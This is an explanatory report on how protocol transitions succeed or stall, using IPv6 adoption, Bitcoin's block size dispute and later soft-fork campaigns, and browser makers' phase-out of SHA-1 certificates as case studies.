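Kuerbis and Mueller explain an operator's choice by comparing two ways to grow:

Cost of growing on IPv4 = new IPv4 addresses + more NAT equipment

Cost of growing with IPv6 = one-off cost of deployment + cost of staying compatible with IPv4

IPv6 addresses themselves cost almost nothing. But operators have no reason to deploy IPv6 unless they expect to grow, and then they choose whichever way of growing costs less.

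Even for a growing network, the savings can take years. In one of the study's simulations, a mobile operator's subscribers increase by 15% a year. IPv6 starts with 44% of its traffic, and that share grows by 5% a year. The operator's need for IPv4 addresses keeps rising for about ten years, until IPv6 carries roughly 74% of the traffic. The need depends on the number of subscribers multiplied by the share of traffic still on IPv4, so it falls only when the IPv4 share shrinks by more than 13% a year. In the first year, IPv6 goes from 44% to about 46%, which shrinks the IPv4 share by only 4%. Starting from 74%, the same 5% growth takes the IPv4 share from 26% to about 22%, a fall of 14%.

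Another simulation models a company network with 10,000 users that grows by 2% a year. The network would need perhaps 1,000 to 1,500 more IPv4 addresses whether or not it deployed IPv6. At the January 2026 average price, those addresses would cost at most $33,000, which is probably too little to justify rebuilding a network.

This comparison was favourable for T-Mobile USA, which added nearly 42 million subscribers between 2012 and 2018 and estimated that moving them to IPv6 would halve its NAT costs. It began with Android phones in 2013 and 2014. In early 2017 it tried to put its iPhone customers on IPv6 alone, but twice had to reverse the change after large customers complained that they could not reach some websites, before succeeding that spring. In India, the mobile company Reliance Jio built a new network with IPv6 as a main protocol, but still bought more than two million IPv4 addresses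 to reach the rest of the internet.

Apple could enforce IPv6 support because developers had to submit their iPhone apps to its App Store. From 1 June 2016, it required every submitted app to work on a network that had only IPv6. IPv6 capability on T-Mobile's network peaked later that year, but Apple had also begun selling phones that supported IPv6 there, so the data don't show how much each change contributed. The servers behind the apps could stay on IPv4 as long as the network operator ran a translator.

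Governments have had less obvious success. Thaler reports that South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives and that Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support IPv6, but that few of these measures were valuable enough to drive much deployment. Yet Belgium reached 59%, the highest level in 2015 to 2017 data from Kuerbis and Mueller. They repeat an account that the country's three leading providers moved to IPv6 together after a conversation with the regulator. If so, getting a few competitors to move at the same time may have mattered more than the legal requirement.

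The US government relied on its own purchasing to promote IPv6. In 2020 the White House budget office told federal agencies to run at least 80% of their networked equipment on IPv6 alone by the end of fiscal year 2025. Earlier federal requirements had already led many cloud companies to build IPv6 services so they could bid for contracts. Those requirements did little to spread IPv6 among other businesses, since just over 10% of the industry websites in a US government survey supported it in December 2018.

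China's 2017 action plan called for 500 million active IPv6 users by the end of 2020. Kuerbis and Mueller found almost no deployment there before the plan, and Palet says progress since then has been very fast. The timing suggests that the plan worked, but the usual outside measurements cannot confirm this. India's telecoms department ordered providers to make new fixed-line retail connections IPv6-capable from 2023. That order cannot explain how adoption began in India, because the country's IPv6 capability was already at least doubling each year between 2015 and 2017.

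### The Internet Architecture Board's advice

The Board has published general advice on such changes. Thaler and Aboba compared successful and unsuccessful protocols, and concluded that the most important things for a new protocol are to meet a real need and to benefit early adopters before others join. Good technical design made little difference at the start. Ideally, every organisation that has to change should gain more than it spends.

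IPv6 met a real need only for networks running short of addresses and gave early adopters very little, so anyone following this advice would have expected a slow start. The advice dates from 2008, when hardly anyone used IPv6, so IPv6 is a reasonably fair test of it. Thaler and Aboba also allow for a protocol whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits at first but which becomes worthwhile as others adopt it, and IPv6 has followed that pattern on mobile networks. They suggest waiting five to ten years before judging a protocol, which was much too short for IPv6. Its adoption did not pass 1% until more than seventeen years after its first specification appeared in December 1995.

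In 2017, Thaler advised transition planners to establish what is already in use, explain each party's incentives and divide the work into phases, with a criterion for moving from one to the next. They should also decide how to measure success, prepare for failure and make sure the people who have to act hear about the plan.

The IPv6 campaign coordinated some of the upgrade well. On World IPv6 Day in 2011, competing companies switched IPv6 on together for a day, so that none would lose customers to a rival if something broke. They had agreed to switch it off afterwards, but some found no problems and left it on. A year later, at World IPv6 Launch, websites turned it on permanently and large internet providers committed to enabling it for at least 1% of their users. The few large content companies that took part accounted for 60 to 70% of T-Mobile's traffic, which made it more worthwhile for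 T-Mobile to convert too.

The weakest part of the IPv6 transition was its incentives. The address registries lowered fees for IPv6 and offered training, with little visible effect, and companies kept saying in surveys that they had no business case. Some advocates damaged their cause by exaggerating the security of IPv6 or predicting that IPv4 addresses would run out years earlier than they did. The original plan also depended on IPv4 fading away. Thaler warns that during a long overlap the old version may spread further, making it harder to remove. He based his advice partly on the history of IPv6, so its good fit with that history is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere.

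### Failure or slow success

The transition has so far failed in its original aim of retiring IPv4. APNIC's *What drives technology adoption in the Internet?* (2020) explains that IPv6-only services become practical only when nearly everyone has dual stack, so the last adopters set the timetable. A reader of APNIC's 2026 article calculated that adoption had risen by about ten percentage points every three years since 2018. At that rate, APNIC's measure would reach 90% in about 2040. Kuerbis and Mueller expected the two protocols to coexist for at least twenty years from 2019. Huston still sees no shared sense of urgency, and expects the internet to become highly fragmented at the level of the protocols that connect it.

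APNIC's 2026 article argues that IPv6 has not failed. It says that the internet is not a command economy, and that providers with heavy investments in IPv4 sensibly kept using it while newer ones built on IPv6 because it was cheaper for them. Half of Google's users moved to IPv6 without anyone having to lose service. Thaler also accepts that two versions can coexist indefinitely if removing the old one is not urgent.

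This second reading is more convincing for a shortage of addresses. A growing network that adopts IPv6 can ease its own shortage even if others refuse, although it must keep paying for translation. If the old version had a security flaw, however, the translators and dual-stack machines that keep everyone connected would also leave the flaw open to attackers.

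## Getting agreement on a disputed change: Bitcoin's block size

Most companies that put off IPv6 saw little to gain from it, but few thought it would do damage. In Bitcoin, many who would have had to accept larger blocks believed the change would ruin the system, and nobody had the authority to overrule them.

### Who can block a rule change

Anyone can propose a change to Bitcoin's rules, usually in a numbered document called a Bitcoin Improvement Proposal (BIP), but several groups must cooperate for the change to take effect. *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus*, by Ren Crypto Fish, Lee and Alden, studies upgrades by looking at each group's powers and incentives. Five groups mattered in the block size dispute.

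Most nodes run a program called Bitcoin Core. Its developers can keep a change out of that program, but they cannot stop a rival team from publishing a version that includes it or make anyone install an update. Miners can decline to build blocks under a new rule, node operators can reject blocks, and exchanges can decide which coin to list as Bitcoin after a split. Holders can sell the coin they like less, which matters to miners because they sell new coins to pay for their machines and electricity.

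Each of these powers lets a group refuse a change. A group that wants a change needs most of the others to accept it, and how many depends on whether the change tightens or loosens the rules.

### Soft forks, hard forks and the 95% threshold

When a node receives two valid chains, it follows the one with more mining work behind it, normally the longer one. A soft fork tightens the rules in a way that old software still accepts. Suppose a new rule bans some kind of payment. Old nodes still accept blocks that leave such payments out. If most miners enforce the ban, they ignore any block that breaks it, and their chain accumulates more work than any alternative. The old nodes then follow that chain, so their operators can upgrade whenever they like.

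A soft fork that only a minority of miners enforce splits the chain. Upgraded nodes stay on the shorter, stricter chain, while old nodes follow the longer one. But old nodes accept both chains as valid, so if the stricter chain ever overtakes the other, they will switch to it, and miners will lose what they earned from the abandoned blocks.

A hard fork is a rule change that old software rejects. A node that enforces a one-megabyte limit will refuse a two-megabyte block no matter how many miners build on it, so the network splits unless everyone upgrades. A node cannot follow both sets of rules at once, unlike a dual-stack laptop, which can use both versions of IP. After a split, the large-block side could lose its chain, because its nodes still accept small blocks and will switch to the small-block chain if it becomes longer. Designers can prevent this with "wipeout protection", such as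 a rule that the first block after the fork must exceed the old limit.

A soft fork is safe only when most of the mining power supports it, so developers wanted a way to count the miners who were ready, and *BIP 9* defined one. Miners signal by setting a particular bit in each block they mine, and nodes count the signals over periods of 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks. The activation threshold, which is the share of blocks that must signal support before a rule change takes effect, is 1,916 of the 2,016 blocks, or 95%. A change that reaches the threshold locks in, and the new rule applies after one more period. Bitcoin Core's *version bits miners faq* (2016) explains that a proposal fails permanently if it hasn't locked in before its timeout.

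So 101 blocks without the signal, 5.01% of the total, could stop a change for that period. Blocking it reliably takes a slightly larger share of the mining power, because miners find blocks at random and supporters need only one good period before the timeout. If everyone else signals, opponents with 6% of the mining power will fall short of 101 blocks in about one period out of 40, which gives them about an even chance of blocking the change for a full year of 26 periods. With 7% they would almost certainly succeed.

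Bitcoin Core's developers described signalling as a way for miners to show readiness. *BIP148 & UASF FAQ*, a guide by campaigners for SegWit, says that it "was never intended to be a vote". But miners who disliked a proposal could still use signalling to veto it.

### Larger blocks or cheap nodes

By 2015 blocks were filling up and fees were rising. The "big blockers" wanted a hard fork to raise the one-megabyte limit so that Bitcoin could remain a cheap way to pay for things. The "small blockers" replied that bigger blocks would make a node more expensive to run. If only companies with data centres could check the chain, everyone else would have to trust them. The engineer Jameson Lopp, who took each side in turn, reduces the argument in *Reflections Upon Bitcoin's Block Size Debate* to a choice between keeping payments cheap and keeping the system cheap to audit.

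The big blockers first tried to bypass Bitcoin Core by publishing their own versions of the software. Mike Hearn released Bitcoin XT in August 2015 with the support of Bitcoin's former lead developer, Gavin Andresen. Its limit would have started at eight megabytes and doubled every two years. Bitcoin Classic followed in 2016 with a proposed limit of two megabytes, and Bitcoin Unlimited let miners and node operators choose their own limits. None of the three attracted enough support for its change to take effect.

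Supporters of larger blocks did some of the damage to their own cause. In *Some reflections on the Bitcoin block size war*, Buterin (2024) recalls poor code, serious security flaws and a long period without wipeout protection. Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a rival to Bitcoin, but he had supported moderately larger blocks at the time, so he is criticizing his own side. Anyone asking thousands of businesses to replace working financial software has to show that the replacement is at least as reliable, and the teams building software for larger blocks did not.

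The small blockers proposed their own change, called Segregated Witness, or SegWit. Every payment carries a signature to prove that the payer owns the coins. SegWit moved the signatures into a separate part of the block that old nodes do not receive and so do not count towards the one-megabyte limit. Upgraded nodes could then in principle handle blocks of up to four megabytes that still satisfied the old nodes' rules. SegWit also fixed a flaw that let outsiders alter a payment's identifier, which had held up plans for the Lightning Network, a system for making small payments outside the chain. Buterin thought the design needlessly complicated compared with simply raising the limit, but it let the developers increase capacity by soft fork, without having to persuade every node operator.

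Activating SegWit still required miners' support. Bitcoin Core included SegWit from late 2016 with the usual 95% threshold, but by May 2017 fewer than 40% of blocks were signalling for it, according to Blockworks' *Bitcoin is still money, 8 years on from the Blocksize War* (2025). SegWit would have failed even with a 55% threshold, so the high threshold does not explain the delay. Bitmain, the largest maker of mining machines, ran one of the pools that held out, and it wanted any deal to include a hard fork to larger blocks.

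Bitmain may have had another motive. In April 2017 the Core developer Gregory Maxwell reported that a Bitmain chip included AsicBoost, a shortcut that could make mining up to 20% more efficient. SegWit would have blocked the hidden form of the shortcut. Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Independence Day* reports that Bitmain denied using it and that nobody proved otherwise. Lopp thinks both camps were sincere except for Bitmain, but the evidence shows only that the company could have lost an advantage under SegWit.

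### The summer of 2017

In May 2017 the investment company Digital Currency Group brought together mining pools, exchanges and payment companies in New York. They agreed on a plan called SegWit2x, which would activate SegWit first and double the block size by hard fork a few months later. Pools with about 80% of the mining power supported this New York Agreement, as did large businesses such as Coinbase. Bitcoin Core's developers took no part in it, and small blockers saw it as a private deal to take over the currency.

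Some small blockers were already organising to pressure miners into signalling for SegWit. In February a pseudonymous developer, Shaolinfry, had suggested a user-activated soft fork, in which nodes begin to enforce a rule on a fixed date whether or not miners signal support for it. The version that caught on was BIP 148. From 1 August 2017, nodes running it would reject every block that did not signal for SegWit. According to the campaigners' guide, more than 80% of nodes already had software that would enforce SegWit once enough blocks signalled for it. If BIP 148 forced miners to signal, those nodes would activate SegWit without another update.

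The plan depended on who joined. If miners with more than half the mining power rejected non-signalling blocks, their chain would outgrow any other, and the remaining miners would have to signal or earn nothing. With less than half, the chain would split, and a chain with little mining power would also be very slow. Bitcoin adjusts mining difficulty only every 2,016 blocks, so a chain with a quarter of the power would need eight weeks instead of two to reach the next adjustment. The campaigners told users not to install the software unless "an economic majority commits to updating", meaning the exchanges, wallets and merchants that give the coins their value. Their list of 23 interested businesses included the wallet maker Trezor and one large miner, Bitfury, but no exchange on the scale of Coinbase.

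Many SegWit supporters disliked BIP 148. Maxwell told the developers' mailing list in April that the engineers had designed SegWit so that miners who ignored it could carry on undisturbed, but BIP 148 would reject their blocks. He saw no need to hurry, and his rule was "First do no harm." The pseudonymous praxeology_guy (2017) replied in *Re* that criticism without an alternative left everyone stuck, and that miners who split off permanently would be no loss. Maxwell also pointed out that early rule changes had all taken effect at a set date or block; miner signalling came later. Bitcoin Magazine calls the user-activated soft fork a novelty, but BIP 148 was new mainly in using a set date to overcome miners who were holding a change back.

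James Hilliard, an engineer at a Bitmain repair business, found a way to reconcile the two campaigns. Under his BIP 91, miners would signal over a much shorter period, with a threshold of 269 out of 336 blocks (80%). Once it took effect, participating miners would reject any block that did not signal for SegWit, so all the remaining blocks would signal for it and SegWit would meet its own 95% threshold. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *BIP 0091*, this activated the existing version of SegWit, so nobody had to release a new version.

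BIP 91 locked in on 20 or 21 July, less than two weeks before the BIP 148 deadline. On 1 August some of the big blockers left and started a new currency, Bitcoin Cash, with eight-megabyte blocks and no SegWit. SegWit locked in on 9 August and took effect on 24 August. The second half of the New York Agreement, a hard fork, was still due in the autumn, but its backers could not get enough of the network to support it and called it off in November.

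### Did the threat of BIP 148 decide it?

Bitcoin Magazine credits BIP 148 with getting miners to accept SegWit. Shaolinfry had predicted that the threat to reject their blocks might be enough by itself, and miners who had held SegWit back for months did give way just before the 1 August deadline. Lopp replies that BIP 148 "never actually triggered", because BIP 91 made it unnecessary. By 1 August, miners had stopped producing the blocks that BIP 148 nodes would have rejected. Nobody knows how many people were running BIP 148 that day.

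The New York Agreement is a good reason to doubt that the threat alone got SegWit activated. Pools with 80% of the mining power had already promised in May to activate it, because they expected a larger block size in return. The deadline better explains why they did it in July, since any later date risked a split. The signatories also knew about the user campaign when they met, and it may have made them more willing to compromise. The record does not show how much each side's pressure contributed.

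The hard fork to double the block size failed even though most of the mining power supported it. The same pools and companies could activate SegWit in a few weeks because that change needed only a majority of miners, and old nodes followed without upgrading. Larger blocks required every node operator to install new software, and many refused.

### Two histories of the same events

The standard books on the dispute disagree about what was at stake. In *The Blocksize War*, Jonathan Bier describes small blockers as defending ordinary users against miners and companies that wanted to change the rules without consulting them. In *Hijacking Bitcoin*, Roger Ver and Steve Patterson argue that a small group of developers turned Bitcoin from electronic cash into "digital gold", helped by forum moderators who deleted opposing posts. They also accuse Blockstream, a company that employed several developers,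 of keeping blocks small so that it could sell ways around the limit.

Lopp finds Bier better at explaining why particular proposals failed, and Ver and Patterson better at showing what Bitcoin lost as a means of payment. Bier concedes that winning did not prove the small blockers right about block size, and that a moderate increase might have kept more merchants. The big blockers' complaint about moderation also has substance. Bier accepts it as valid, and Buterin quotes a moderator of the main Bitcoin forum on Reddit who invited dissatisfied users to leave, even if they made up 90% of users. Lopp doubts that the moderation mattered much, because the arguments continued for years on Twitter and elsewhere.

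Buterin agrees with Ver on the larger questions and with Bier on many of the details. He still believes blocks needed to grow, but he blames big blockers more than small blockers for the lack of a compromise. Small blockers were at first open to modest increases, such as a plan to go to two, four and then eight megabytes, while big blockers came to reject almost any limit. Buterin would have split the burden between larger blocks and higher fees, with each growing tenfold if demand grew a hundredfold.

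Buterin's most useful criticism is that small blockers said "users" should decide but never defined who the users were or how to measure their wishes. Big blockers proposed mining power, companies' public statements, and social media opinion as measures, but small blockers rejected all three. He describes the New York Agreement as an attempt to provide the consensus that small blockers kept demanding. Without an agreed measure, either side could interpret the same events as a popular victory or a coup. Buterin also describes a "one-sided competence trap", in which most of the skilled people gather on one side and the opposition learns to complain but not to build. Bitcoin Cash later split twice more.

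### BIP 110: similar pressure, opposite result

In 2026 another group of Bitcoin users tried to impose a rule by refusing blocks. Since 2022 people had been storing images and other files in Bitcoin payments. *BIP 110* (Ohm, 2025) proposed a soft fork that would ban most ways of storing more than 256 bytes in one piece, for one year. The pseudonymous Dathon Ohm argued that a miner collects the fee for a stored file once, while every node operator has to download and keep the file without payment. Ohm admitted that users could still break a file into pieces or disguise it, but thought the rule would send "a clear message". Three hours after the proposal was announced, opponents demonstrated this weakness by storing its whole text in a payment that obeyed its limits.

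The activation threshold was 1,109 of 2,016 blocks, or 55%. As with BIP 148, a period of compulsory signalling followed, in which nodes running BIP 110 would reject blocks from miners who had not cooperated. In *ReducedData Temporary Softfork (BIP-110/RDTS)*, a request to add the change to Bitcoin Core, its proposer hoped that activation would "heal the divide in our community".

Supporters of BIP-110 argued that miners would give in because setting the signalling bit costs almost nothing, while a miner on the wrong side of a split could lose 3.125 bitcoin for every block. They expected miners to wait until the last moment and then rush to join once 30 to 40% were signalling. Lopp (2026) lists these arguments with open contempt in *BIP-110 Post Mortem*, but his figures for what followed match those of less partisan observers. Signalling peaked at about 2.5%, and the only pool in support was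 Ocean, with around 1% of the mining power.

| | BIP 148, 2017 | BIP 110, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule change | SegWit, which made room for more payments | Limits on stored data |
| Normal activation threshold | 95% | 55% |
| Signalling before the deadline | Under 40% for SegWit in May, then at least 80% for BIP 91 in July | About 2.5% at most |
| Mining power that had agreed to the change | About 80%, through the New York Agreement | About 1% |
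| Result | SegWit took effect without splitting off its supporters | Supporters left on a chain that almost stopped |

Compulsory signalling began on 8 August 2026 at block 961,632. BIP 110 nodes rejected nearly every miner's blocks for lacking the signalling bit, and so split from the network weeks before any limit on data was due to apply. A single group of anonymous miners extended the nodes' chain by two blocks and gave up. In the discussion of *BIP 110* (Atack, 2026), a proposal to mark the plan as closed, the developer Murch noted that the main chain had meanwhile grown by 134 blocks. The Defiant's *BIP-110 Bitcoin Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Its Only Miner Quits* reports that Ocean had directed some customers' machines to the breakaway chain for about 18 hours and would refund them roughly 0.3 bitcoin. The anonymous miners returned the next day and added two more blocks, bringing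 the total to four by Lopp's count.

Supporters describe the same events very differently. Luke Dashjr maintains Bitcoin Knots, an alternative to Bitcoin Core, and was Ocean's chief technology officer. In *Draft BIP*, he says that BIP 110 was in force and that nearly all miners deliberately broke it, so the miners were the ones who left Bitcoin, in "a hostile hard fork". He calls the chain that everyone else uses "Spamcoin". Greg Tonoski, replying to Atack, estimated that 18,000 nodes were enforcing the new rules, although one person can run many nodes cheaply.

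Dashjr does not dispute that the chain nearly stopped. He puts its mining power at about 0.15% of the earlier total. At that rate, each block would take four or five days, and the next difficulty adjustment would be about 25 years away. His remedy was to change the mining hash function so that existing machines could not take part. That change is a hard fork, so the soft-fork campaign ended in a separate currency. By his numbering, the old kind of mining ended at block 961,639, which implies eight blocks on the breakaway chain rather than four.

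Dashjr's reasoning is close to a slogan from the small-block victory of 2017, that users decide the rules by choosing what their nodes accept. Each node operator can choose, but nobody else has to value the coins on the resulting chain. Bier's version of the principle referred to economically active users, and Lopp found that almost none of the larger exchanges, wallets or companies supported BIP 110. Under the proposal, miners would also give up fees, whereas SegWit offered room for more payments. Lowering the threshold from 95% to 55% did not help BIP 110, which had only 2.5% support. Two cases cannot prove a general rule, but they suggest that a deadline can speed up a change that most of the powerful parties will tolerate.

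### Emergencies

Bitcoin can change much faster when nobody disputes the aim. On 11 March 2013, a miner running the new version 0.8 of the software produced an unusually large block. Older versions rejected it because they used a different database, which hit an obscure limit. The chain split, although nobody had intended to change a rule. Most of the mining power was on version 0.8's side, but the developers asked the big pools to go back to version 0.7 because every node could accept the chain that the older versions followed. BTC Guild, then the largest pool, agreed and gave up rewards it had already earned. After about six hours that chain was ahead, and the network discarded 24 blocks from the other one. The developers then gave everyone still on the old software until 15 May to upgrade or change a setting.

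In September 2018, a developer working on Bitcoin Cash reported a worse flaw, which allowed a specially made block to crash Bitcoin Core nodes. Within hours, Core developers realised that in recent versions a miner could also use the flaw to spend the same coin twice in one payment, creating money from nothing. They contacted a large mining pool privately and released a fixed version the next day, describing it publicly only as a fix for the crash. They revealed the rest two days later, when they believed more than half of the mining power had upgraded. A majority would give other nodes considerable protection, because upgraded miners would reject any block that created false money and build a longer chain without it.

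Both repairs depended on a few large pools that the developers could reach in an evening. Small blockers had warned against this concentration of power. But the pools could not impose a change of their own this way, because they had cooperated only while everyone wanted the same thing. A split or unlimited new coins would have made every miner's and holder's bitcoin worth less, so the first pool to act was not sacrificing its own interests for others who might never follow.

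Even when miners agree to an upgrade, they may not have done the work it requires. In July 2015 a soft fork called BIP 66, which required a stricter format for signatures, passed its 95% threshold. A miner who had not upgraded then produced an invalid block, and other miners extended it to a chain of six blocks before the valid chain overtook them. The campaigners for BIP 148 later wrote that more than half of the mining power had signalled for the upgrade without installing it. The usual explanation is that many miners, to save a few seconds, started work on top of each new block before checking it, so even those with the right software did not always use it. Two years later, in his exchange with praxeology_guy, Maxwell said that many miners still frequently took this risk.

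### Quantum-resistant signatures

Bitcoin now needs a change as urgent as those repairs and as large in scale as the block size dispute. Its signatures rely on elliptic curve cryptography, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could let an attacker work out an owner's secret key from the public one and spend the coins. On 3 December 2026, nine developers announced in *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) that they were making quantum-resistant signatures their top priority. They cited discoveries that the US government had referred to the day before, but they knew of no concrete attack and had no inside information.

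Draft proposals already exist, but nobody has settled on one. The nine intend to write a set of proposals by the end of January 2027, covering a signature scheme, how it fits into Bitcoin's payment language, and at least one new type of address to hold coins. They signed as individuals and left adoption to Bitcoin's users. They include Pieter Wuille, who introduced SegWit, and Matt Corallo, who worked on the 2018 repair.

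A soft fork could add the new signatures, as one did for SegWit, and few people have a reason to oppose an option they don't have to use. Protecting existing coins will be harder because each holder has to move their own. At the old limit of 4,000 payments per block, moving 100 million separate holdings in one payment each would take almost six months, even if the network handled no other payments. Quantum-resistant signatures are also generally much longer than today's, so later payments would need more space and the argument over block size could return.

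Some owners have died or lost their keys and will never move their coins. If the old signatures remain valid, whoever first builds a suitable quantum computer could take those coins and sell them, which would hurt other holders. A soft fork could freeze the coins by refusing the old signatures after some date, but it would also take money from living owners who missed the deadline. Holders agree that they want protection from theft, but they might not agree to a freeze.

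## Setting a cut-off date and enforcing it: SHA-1 certificates

A freeze on old Bitcoin signatures would need a cut-off date, an announced date after which somebody refuses the old version. Between 2014 and 2017, browser makers used this approach to move nearly all web traffic off certificates signed with SHA-1, which cryptographers had known to be weak since 2005.

### From a collision to a forged certificate

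A collision occurs when two different files have the same hash. Sleevi (2015), in *Concerns with the proposal for LV certificates*, quotes an outline of how an attacker could use one to forge a certificate. The attacker creates two certificates that collide, one for a domain he owns and one for the site he wants to impersonate, then copies the certificate authority's signature from the first to the second.

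The authority adds details of its own before signing, such as a serial number, and the two hashes will match only if the attacker has predicted those details. In 2008 researchers managed this with MD5, the predecessor of SHA-1. They obtained a certificate that could have been used to impersonate any site on the web, according to Cloudflare's *SHA-1 Deprecation* (2015). Random serial numbers make the attack much harder, but a browser can't determine from a certificate how the authority chose its number.

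Spies used the same trick in the Flame malware, discovered in 2012, which relied on a certificate forged through an MD5 collision using a then-unpublished method. Mill, in *Why Google is Hurrying the Web to Kill SHA-1*, concludes that people should assume the worst attacks are secret. He repeats a 2012 estimate that a SHA-1 collision would cost $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. In October 2015, researchers put the cost at $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing time, according to Netcraft's *One million SSL certificates still using "insecure" SHA-1 algorithm* (2015).

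On 23 February 2017, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues released the first public SHA-1 collision, a pair of PDF files with different contents and the same hash (*Announcing the first SHA1 collision*, 2017). Finding it took about 9.2 quintillion (2⁶³) hash computations, roughly 130,000 times fewer than brute force would need. The search still used 6,500 years of processor time and 110 years of graphics processor time. Forging a certificate would have been harder, because the attacker must start from two texts that differ in specific places, such as the domain name.

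### Nine years of recommendations

The US standards agency NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013, according to NIST's *Research Results on SHA-1 Collisions* (2017). The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, also recommended in 2011 that authorities stop using SHA-1 as soon as possible. But in February 2014 more than 98% of the web's certificates still had SHA-1 signatures.

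In August 2014, Ryan Sleevi, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, wrote on a mailing list of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, that certificate authorities kept issuing SHA-1 certificates because any authority that refused would lose customers to one that still sold them. Microsoft had announced in November 2013 that authorities must stop issuing them by 1 January 2016 and that Windows would reject them a year later. But it had left itself so much room to change the plan that authorities didn't take it seriously. SHA-1 certificates valid beyond the start of 2016 made up 9.6% of all those Google had recorded in 2012 and 2013, and about 14% once the figures extended into 2014.

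Sleevi wanted to avoid repeating the retirement of MD5. Chrome could not drop MD5 until December 2011, three years after researchers obtained their forged certificate, and even then the change broke security products inside companies. He proposed that Chrome start warning users about SHA-1 within months.

The Forum's rules then became stricter. In March, Wilson's draft *SHA1 Deprecation Ballot* (2014) said only that authorities "SHOULD" begin to migrate. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 118* (2014), which passed in October by 27 votes to 1, said that they "MUST NOT" issue new SHA-1 certificates for websites from 1 January 2016. The ballot cited software makers' announcements that they would drop SHA-1 and used the deadline Microsoft had already set, so the authorities were formally adopting a decision that the browser makers had made.

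### Warnings tied to the expiry date

Chrome's warnings began in November 2014 and depended on when a site's certificate was due to expire. Chromium's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (2014) set out three stages, one for each new version of the browser.

| SHA-1 certificate expires | Chrome 39 | Chrome 40 | Chrome 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2015 | No warning | No warning | No warning |
| January to May 2016 | No warning | No warning | Yellow triangle |
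| June to December 2016 | No warning | Yellow triangle | Yellow triangle |
| 2017 or later | Yellow triangle | Blank page icon, as for an unencrypted site | Red cross, with "https" struck through |

A shop that bought a one-year SHA-1 certificate in December 2014 could switch at its next renewal without ever seeing a warning, but if it had bought a three-year certificate instead, its customers would have seen a red cross once they had Chrome 41. The warnings therefore made long SHA-1 certificates unattractive two years before the cut-off and spread the replacements over many months. Without them, authorities could have continued until the last day of 2015 to sell SHA-1 certificates that ran into 2019.

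Some authorities thought this unnecessary. One participant in the Chromium discussion pointed out that a collision helps an attacker only when an authority signs something new. To forge a copy of an existing certificate, the attacker would have to match a hash chosen without his involvement, which is far harder. On this view, authorities could simply stop issuing SHA-1 certificates in 2016 and let the old ones expire by April 2019. Sleevi answered that a browser can't know when an authority signed a certificate. The authority fills in the issue date itself, and he said that authorities often entered a false one. An authority gains nothing by misstating the expiry date, because an earlier date shortens the certificate's life and a later one triggers the warning.

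Symantec, then a large certificate authority, objected that site owners had too little time. It said the industry had recently retired short 1,024-bit keys by agreeing on a date, without warnings or trouble. But Sleevi had already pointed out in the same discussion that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had been trying to retire those keys for five years. Critics also noted that Google's own sites still used SHA-1. Google replaced its certificates every three months, so none lasted long enough to trigger a warning. Mill thought other companies should do the same, because anyone who replaces certificates every few months can change the hash function at the same time.

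### How quickly websites changed

No single survey covers the whole period, but three together allow a comparison over time. SSL Pulse tracks popular sites, and Qualys' *SHA1 Deprecation* (2014) and PKI Consortium's *What Will Happen With SHA-1 and Browser Users on January 1st, 2016?* cite its results. Mozilla's *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2016) reports what Firefox encountered while people browsed. The Register's *Time's up for SHA-1 hash algo, but one in five websites still use it* (2017) reports the findings of a scan of about 11 million public sites by Venafi, which sells certificate management.

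| Survey | Earlier share using SHA-1 | Later share using SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Popular sites (SSL Pulse) | About 85%, September 2014 | About 16%, December 2015 |
| Web use seen by Firefox | 3.5%, May 2016 | 0.8%, October 2016 |
| Public sites found by Venafi | 35%, November 2016 | About 20%, March 2017 |

Venafi's figures look far worse than Firefox's because Venafi's scan gave a forgotten server the same weight as a bank. Venafi also gains customers when companies worry about their certificates. But InfoQ's *Google, Microsoft, and Mozilla Urge Site Operators to Replace SHA–1 Certificates* quotes Venafi acknowledging that the most popular sites had mostly moved off SHA-1. The browser makers had protected nearly all visits to websites, but millions of little-used sites still had SHA-1 certificates.

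In October 2015, Netcraft counted nearly a million SHA-1 certificates still in use. Authorities had issued over 120,000 of them that year, but only 3,900 of those ran past the start of 2017, so most buyers had avoided Chrome's harshest warning, the red cross. Yet about 256,000 SHA-1 certificates of all ages were due to expire after that date, roughly as many as in February 2014, and thousands of owners had apparently tolerated the red cross for months. Some of the progress also came from an unrelated emergency, the Heartbleed bug of 2014. It forced owners to replace around half a million certificates, and by then many authorities were issuing new ones with SHA-256, a member of the stronger SHA-2 family.

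Browsers dealt with most of the remaining SHA-1 certificates by refusing them. In *SHA-1 Certificates in Chrome*, Whalley (2016) announced that Chrome 56, due at the end of January 2017, would stop trusting SHA-1 certificates from public authorities. Firefox began refusing them for some users that month and for everyone on 24 February, the day after the first public collision. In *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web*, Mozilla (2017) expected this to affect well under 0.1% of web traffic. Microsoft had planned to act on 14 February but waited until 9 May, when it released updates that blocked sites using these certificates in Edge and Internet Explorer (Microsoft, 2017). Google had wanted the web to move off SHA-1 before anyone publicly demonstrated an attack, and Chrome stopped trusting the certificates about a month before the collision.

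In an earlier attempt, Firefox was supposed to refuse any SHA-1 certificate dated after 1 January 2016, but Mozilla had to withdraw the block. Mozilla's *Security/CryptoEngineering/SHA-1* attributes this to security appliances that intercept all of a user's connections and present their own certificates. If an appliance used SHA-1, refusing its certificates affected every secure site the user visited. The second time, Mozilla increased the number of affected users in steps.

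### Why site owners gave in

Ozment and Schechter's model allows for a mandate backed by a fine larger than the cost of adopting. A browser warning works like such a fine, although no government collects it. A shop loses sales the day its customers see a red cross, whereas a forged certificate is a remote danger that would mostly harm the customers. The penalty could be fairly small because complying was cheap. Most certificate authorities replaced SHA-1 certificates for free, according to Qualys, and almost all current browsers already accepted SHA-256.

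Complying still took work. Windows Server 2003 could not use the new certificates without a patch or an upgrade, and many companies had no list of the certificates they owned. Netcraft also describes sites that upgraded but still triggered the warning, because visitors' computers had stored an old SHA-1 certificate belonging to the certificate authority and used it instead of the new one.

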